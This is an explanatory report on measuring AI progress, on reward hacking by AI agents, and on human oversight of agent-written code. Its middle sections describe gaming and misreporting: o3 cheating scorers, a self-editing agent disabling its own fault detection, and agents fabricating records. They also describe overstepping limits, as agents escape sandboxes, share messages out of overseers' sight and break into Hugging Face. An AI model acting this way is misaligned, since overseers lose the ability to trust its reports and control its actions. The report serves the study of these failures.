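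In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times are all too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor too, so the growth rate is unaffected.

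An error that grows with the length of the task would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. They would finish those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so the long tasks would appear shorter than they are and METR would underestimate progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

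Even an accurate time horizon covers a narrow range of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged between its original tasks and real jobs. A computer could score every task, none involved other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research. Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. These objections cast doubt on the trend only if the gap between the tests and other work is changing.

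### Whether the units are equal

Lewis raises a more basic problem. To say that progress has become twice as fast, we need units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at any point on the scale, but nobody has shown that an extra ECI point is always the same increase in capability. Similarly, if one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50% better.

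The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Epoch AI chose a standard curve, but other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad shape of the trend. The larger problem is that the index measures a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, which may not rise in proportion to anything people care about.

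Scales that rank models in the same order can give different results for whether progress is speeding up. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points on the index in one year and 26 in the next. Measured in points, progress has become nearly twice as fast. If each point represents 3% less improvement than the one before, the two years contain almost the same amount of progress. If progress is measured in hours added to the time horizon, and the horizon doubles every five points, a horizon of one hour grows to 7 hours after the first year and about 256 after the second, so the second year's gain is around 40 times the first.

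Lewis shows that measuring capability in hours leads to strange conclusions. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need rises exponentially, so steady improvement by AI would look exponential in human hours.

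One reply is that no smooth change of scale can remove a sudden bend from a trend. If each point counts for 3% less than the last, the acceleration in the example disappears, but the earlier progress, a steady 14 points a year, becomes progress that slows by about a third every year. The bend would still be there, as the point where progress stopped slowing down. Sceptics can fairly reject the claim that progress is exactly twice as fast, but they still need to explain the bend.

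Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain at least the bend in 2024. Researchers were introducing many new benchmarks at the time, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate models more sharply than older tests do. For example, if a model's chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. The index estimates α to allow for such differences, but this works properly only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If they don't, a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models.

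METR's original suite similarly combined very short software tasks with longer ones. Lewis found that the time-horizon trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. Oddly, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

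Defenders of the measures point out that several of them show the same acceleration. Epoch AI accepts, as Lewis acknowledges, that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But it treats a change in the trend as a real change in the pace of progress. It found the 2024 acceleration in the ECI, time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in the fourth measure, a single benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis answers that the first three could share the same distortion, since they all moved towards longer or more difficult reasoning tasks.

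Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. That evidence also concerns 2024, so the explanation could account for METR's result only if the same thing happened again after October 2025. METR saw sample tasks and other internal records as well as scores, and its interviews also pointed to faster progress. Outsiders can't check how much those records support the index, so the benchmark problem could have recurred.

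### Data that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from running all of Anthropic's models, including old and unreleased ones, on a fixed set of benchmarks difficult enough to last several years. New benchmarks could then no longer create a bend in the trend. The date and compute for each training run would also help. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, later models would stay about six points above the old trend, but if improvement continues at 1.9 times the old rate, the gap would keep growing by about a point a month.

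A series of unusually large training runs could still look like sustained acceleration. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute would separate gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger models. Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would help show whether Anthropic has been catching up or whether the whole field has sped up.

Progress can also be checked in money instead of index points. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and people spent an estimated 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each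 further 1% gain.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The human costs are very uncertain, and this is only one contest, but METR could repeat it with newer models to see how quickly the horizon rises. The contest also measures something closer to AI research than most benchmarks do.

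Revenue is easier to count but harder to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth therefore sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

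## Do AI agents exploit the measures they are scored on?

AI agents sometimes raise their benchmark scores without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. A score raised this way is not evidence of progress. Goodhart's law predicts this behavior, and researchers have recorded many cases in AI research and software engineering.

### Cheating on research-engineering tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer and timed the program. o3's program took the answer the scorer had already computed instead of doing the calculation, and it interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

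METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated every time. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given o3 the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

METR's staff looked for exploits on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores. That doesn't work on HCAST, where an honest success can also get the maximum score, so another model read the outputs and flagged suspicious ones for people to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, they found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both methods. There were probably others that neither method caught.

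Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the cheating on the processor program, because o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether its plan fitted the user's intention. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports METR's results for one task on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when METR asked o3 to use methods the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences could be chance, but neither instruction stopped the cheating.

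People who did METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few used.

An agent can also score well on a measure without cheating and still produce poor work. METR gave an agent a small set of real tasks from its 2025 trial with experienced developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. If developers train an agent only to pass tests, the training doesn't reward it for writing code that other people can maintain.

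### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. The researchers noticed that it sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, so they asked it to fix this and scored new versions on how well they fixed it. One version got a perfect score by disabling part of the detection system, and it continued to make false claims. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change. This is only one case, but it is close to what people fear from recursive self-improvement, because the agent changed its own code in a way that made a fault harder to see.

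Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a stronger safeguard in a similar system. One agent improves programs using scores it can see. A second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it leads to better results on hidden data. Over eight days, the system produced 99 rewrites and kept seven.

The researchers then measured reward hacking on a type of programming task that they hadn't used to select the rewrites. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. Selecting by hidden scores should favour honest versions, because exploiting the visible score doesn't help a version unless the hidden score has the same flaw. But the rewrites also changed how the agent searched for solutions and managed its memory, which may explain part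 of the fall.

### When training rewards cheating

Cheating that succeeds during training can change more than how a model does its tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could exploit. The goal was working code, and the measure was whether the code passed its tests.

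The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. The usual training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but the problems remained in more complex tasks.

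The remedy that helped most was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules in general. Rogero notes that the technique is still poorly understood and has gaps, and that its inventors recommend combining it with other defences.

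The researchers chose exploitable tasks and told the model how to exploit them, so the rates they measured don't predict how often ordinary training would produce sabotage. The experiment does show that a flaw in a programming test can make a model less trustworthy at unrelated work. Inoculation reduces that danger, but a developer who wants working code still has to fix the test.

### Rates in 2026

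METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of deception or overreach, and that 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

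Harder tasks would raise the percentage of successes that come from cheating, even if agents were no more inclined to cheat. Suppose agents cheat successfully in 4 of every 100 attempts. If they also succeed honestly in 80, cheating accounts for about 5% of successes. If the tasks are harder and they succeed honestly in only 20, it accounts for about 17%.

Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it. When models could remember earlier games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

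Rogero collects some much higher rates. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, in which models recreate a program without seeing its source code. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. Opus 4.8 might have solved some of those tasks without retrieving a solution, but its score is a poor measure of how many.

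How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the type of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks and neither told them to cheat nor forbade it. An AI evaluator read the full record of each attempt, with help from automatic checks. Models cheated on 30.5% of the open-ended research tasks but only 2.9% of the tasks that asked for a specific piece of software. In one open-ended task, every model that took part wrote its own evaluation and graded itself.

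All 17 models cheated on at least three tasks, but a model's general ability had almost no relationship to how often it cheated. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In two studies they generally did, with exceptions for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other, but in a third they cheated less. More capable models may find more exploits, but they can also solve more tasks honestly.

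AI agents now cheat often enough to make some capability measurements unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
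|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggested, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

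According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in the company's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

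Fewer flags could also mean that a model hides its behaviour better. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. This could be a warning sign, because Sol may have recognised tests without writing it down, but it may also have been worse at recognising them.

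There is no good evidence that the problem was shrinking across the industry in 2026. Some models cheat less than their predecessors. In 2025, for example, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reported that Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But nobody has published a series of cheating rates for successive models on the same tasks that could show an overall trend, and the most serious known case happened in July 2026.

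### The Hugging Face incident

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their behaviour to that model's training in May.

OpenAI trains agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent can reach. Some of the training tasks were impossible by mistake. One required files from the internet, but the agent had no internet access. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the store to reach the internet.

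Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training strengthened it. OpenAI later found that cheating, attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication had all become more common during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response knew about the message board.

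The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they created on 8 July.

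In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose formula appeared earlier, studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from that board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, the roughly 1,200 agents using the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

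The agents divided up the work, and some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says a search for solutions online was one of the main causes, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four other services. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to help.

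Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a shorter summary of the investigation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, although all the examples the investigators saw were small tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

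Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it hadn't been running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

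### The pause and where the computing power went

OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the sandboxes and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that other work resumed as it met stricter security requirements, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

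OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during training or testing. This adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would give an agent with an impossible task an honest way to earn a reward.

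On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for a separate reason, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

During the next week, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning GPUs, and the total fell by only about 2%.

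The restriction therefore moved computing power to other models and barely reduced the total used. If Astra was much more dangerous than the others, this was a sensible result, because the riskiest work shrank and little capacity was left unused. But researchers may be able to use what they learn from other models to improve Astra later. Slowing AI development as a whole would require limiting total computing power as well as access to one model.

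### Faulty tests or stronger optimisation

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in. It also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. In preliminary tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that better tests would help, since task type explained much more of the variation in cheating than model choice did.

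Other evidence suggests that fixing individual tests won't be enough. The cheating became more common as OpenAI's training continued, even though the company was already trying to patch reward hacks. Rogero describes a similar problem at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, where agents looked for other ways to find answers after the team blocked one. The programmer Willison (2026) suspects that the key to understanding the incident is that it originated in training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

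Both explanations can be true, because the amount of cheating depends on how many tests have faults and on how good agents are at finding them. Suppose 500 of a developer's 10,000 training tasks have a faulty test, and agents find and exploit a tenth of the faults. They will cheat on 50 tasks. If the developer then fixes half the faults, but better agents exploit 40% of those that remain, they will cheat on 100. Cheating will have doubled even though the developer halved the number of faults, and training will then reinforce it.

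On balance, the evidence favours this combined explanation. Broken tasks were a major cause of the July incident, and fixing them should prevent a lot of cheating. But developers need increasingly hard tasks to train better agents, and OpenAI says its training is so large and complex that it is difficult to ensure every task works as intended. To keep cheating from growing, developers would have to remove faults faster than agents get better at finding them, or teach agents not to exploit the faults they find.

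Experiments could show how much each cause matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain the model without parts of that data. If a model trained without the faulty tasks stopped trying to cheat, even when given an impossible task, developers could concentrate on finding and repairing the faulty tasks. If it still cheated, they would have to look for the cause elsewhere in its training.

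## Can people still understand and check what the agents produce?

A developer can repair a faulty training task only if someone finds the fault. Agents now write code and run experiments much faster than people can read the results, so the people responsible for the work may no longer know what is in it. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the development process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking agents' work for errors.

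Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much a company could provide with its expertise, staff time and tools. Achieved oversight is how much it does provide, which can be less than its capacity if it does less than it could to save time or money. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus achieved oversight.

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week that each need careful review. Staff have time to review 80 but review only 60, so 40 go without careful review. Agents then triple the number of changes and free enough time for staff to review 120. Staff review all 120, twice as many as before, but 180 now go without careful review. If better agents made so few mistakes that only 130 of the 300 changes needed careful review, 10 of those would go without it.

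Automation can therefore widen or narrow the gap. Agents can take over routine work, and AI tools may make checking easier. But researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which increases the demand for checking. Researchers who stop writing code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer researchers. A bad decision about a single training run could also do more harm if each new model is a bigger jump than the last.

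### Five ways to track the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers. Five are especially useful for tracking how well people oversee agents.

| Metric | What it would reveal | Cost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI influences choices such as launching a training run, and how people check its advice | A survey at each major decision, once the company has agreed which decisions count | Staff may play down AI's role, and the answers don't show whether the decisions were good |
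| Researchers' time | Whether people spend their time doing research, directing agents or reviewing their work | Tracking software, and a way to protect privacy | An hour of review can be careful or careless, and software can't record thinking away from the screen |
| Retrospectives on defects | How many mistakes get past each level of review | The most work of the five, because the company has to label AI output and follow it for months | Nobody can count a defect that nobody has found |
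| Subversion incidents | How often agents sabotage experiments, manipulate tests or hide misbehaviour | Monitoring systems, engineers and computing power | The count rises when monitoring improves and misses agents that avoid detection |
| AI permissions | What agents may do without a person's approval | Fairly low, since companies already set these rules | Staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them |

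The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap itself. A company would randomly sample AI-produced code changes, analyses and training-run logs, and record who reviewed each one, any problems with it, how serious they were and when somebody noticed them.

The recorded defect rate could still be badly misleading. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect. In one quarter, agents make 1,000 changes and staff find 40 of the 50 defects. In the next, agents make 2,000 changes and hurried staff find only 30 of the 100 defects. The recorded rate falls from 4% to 1.5%, while the number of undiscovered defects rises from 10 to 70.

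A company could correct for this by planting faults itself. If staff find 30% of the planted faults, dividing the recorded 1.5% by 0.3 gives the true rate of 5%, provided the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Chan and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled environment and measures how often the company's safeguards catch the attempt.

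The metrics are more informative when read together. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI's advice is reliable, but would be worrying if defects were also becoming more common. But most of the metrics would show a problem only after it had developed.

### More code for each comment

AI companies publish little of this information, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source projects, where anyone can see the code and the reviews. They examined 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations. They included all public repositories from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft.

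The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. The researchers counted only reviews and comments that people made within eight weeks of each pull request's submission, so that older pull requests wouldn't have more time to collect them.

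By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI, such as a label added by a coding agent. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines of code in that quarter, up 183% from about 6,300 in early 2024.

People reviewed about 80% of the merged changes that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in 2024. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of active contributors instead of by their number of changes, so a few busy projects may explain it.

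The review rate fell much further for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers call them fleet operators because they appear to use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the rate fell only to about 40%. The accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

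Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote about four comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI and 36% for changes with it.

Reviewers seem to have written about as many comments as in 2024 but spread them over two to three times as much code, so the lower comment rate doesn't necessarily mean they did less reviewing. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted about 2.3 times as much code as before. At 46% of the old comment rate, that gives about 1.1 times as many comments. For those with detected AI use, three times the code at 36% of the old rate gives almost the same result. The calculation is rough because the comment rates and the code totals cover different sets of changes.

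Some of the extra code may have needed little attention. The line counts include automatically generated files and code copied from elsewhere, and AI reviewers may have caught simple mistakes before a person looked. The study didn't measure how many mistakes reviewers missed, so it is better evidence that human reviewers are stretched than that the software has become worse.

### How much researchers at AI companies still read

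People at AI companies rely on agents more heavily than most open-source contributors do. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing code would need 32 hours to keep up with the eightfold growth in merged code at the same reading speed.

A review bottleneck at least means that some code is still waiting for a person to read it, but a company can remove the bottleneck by having people read less of the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had reached a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing towards a stage where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

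Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe a similar change. Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and warned that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. The other, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

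An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These are individual impressions, and others describe keeping more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that in March 2026 Pachocki was letting AI code experiments that used to take him a week, but would not let it design a whole system. Infobae reports that in November some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

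People were also still closely involved in longer tasks at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed an intervention. An AI classifier estimated these times and checked whether the agent had succeeded and whether anyone had intervened. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention doesn't prove that anyone understood the code. A researcher might read the agent's program and find a mistaken assumption, or might just see an error message and tell the agent to try again. A fall in the intervention rate would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them.

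### Learning with an assistant

People who let AI write their code may also become less able to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half of them a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions on request. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. They then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors.

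The group with AI scored 17% lower. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if the scores were normally distributed, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. According to Engineer's Codex, the gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, which are especially relevant to supervising agents. The median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

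Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over the coding | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
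| Relied on it more as they went along | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

The top group let AI write code and still did very well on the quiz, which suggests that people can use AI this way without giving up understanding. But each group had only a few people. They also chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

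The experiment was also short, used a model that was old by late 2026, and tested people on something new to them. It doesn't show that experienced researchers forget what they already know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI, but later do no better, or do worse, without it. The results varied a lot with how people used the AI, and the paper says current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

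AI can also lead people to work in areas they know less well. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some were learning new skills from AI as they worked. Until they have learned enough, they are poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

### An oral examination for research teams

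None of Chan and colleagues' metrics directly tests whether people understand the work, and none has a threshold at which a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors, preferably from outside the company, would question the people responsible for a piece of research and pause the work if those people couldn't explain it.

The auditors would first spend about two weeks learning how the company works, with access to its code, documents and plans. They would then choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code with fewer review comments. A contribution, such as the pretraining filter in the earlier example, is a piece of work with a single purpose, however many agents and code changes it involved.

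The auditors would study the filter without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for the team to learn what it should already know. The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No one would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could explain each important part.

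How much they would have to know depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding** of the filter's design, how its code behaves and why the team made its main decisions.
- **Familiarity** with the experimental results and how the team analysed them.
- **Limited understanding** of the trained model's internals. The team wouldn't have to explain exactly why the filtered text improved the model, since AI researchers often can't explain such things.

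Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented team that built a system to test many versions of a model and automatically send the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the system ignores tests that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague discovers that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. Nobody knows whether the system has ever sent out a model that hadn't finished testing. The team fails the audit, even though its code had passed every automated test and someone had reviewed each change.

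After a failure, the team would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it, including internal releases. Work could resume once the auditors had confirmed that the team understood what it had built. A team with a less serious gap would pass conditionally, with a deadline for fixing it. Repeated failures could suspend a whole unit's permission to release anything and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

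Teams could appeal, but the pause would normally continue during the appeal. The company couldn't punish individuals for failing, because fear of punishment would encourage people to hide what they didn't know.

### What a pass would show

A pass is evidence that a team knows what it did, but the team may still have made a poor scientific decision. In a second invented example, an engineer throws out an odd test result, repeats the test and publishes the new score. The engineer cannot justify doing this and admits it when questioned. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more careful, because the engineer understands what happened.

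Some evidence suggests that tests without AI can separate people whose AI-assisted work looks equally good. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. Some also entered major contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. However, the study was observational, and contest problems are much easier to mark than an oral examination about a research project.

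Auditors would see only a sample of the work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

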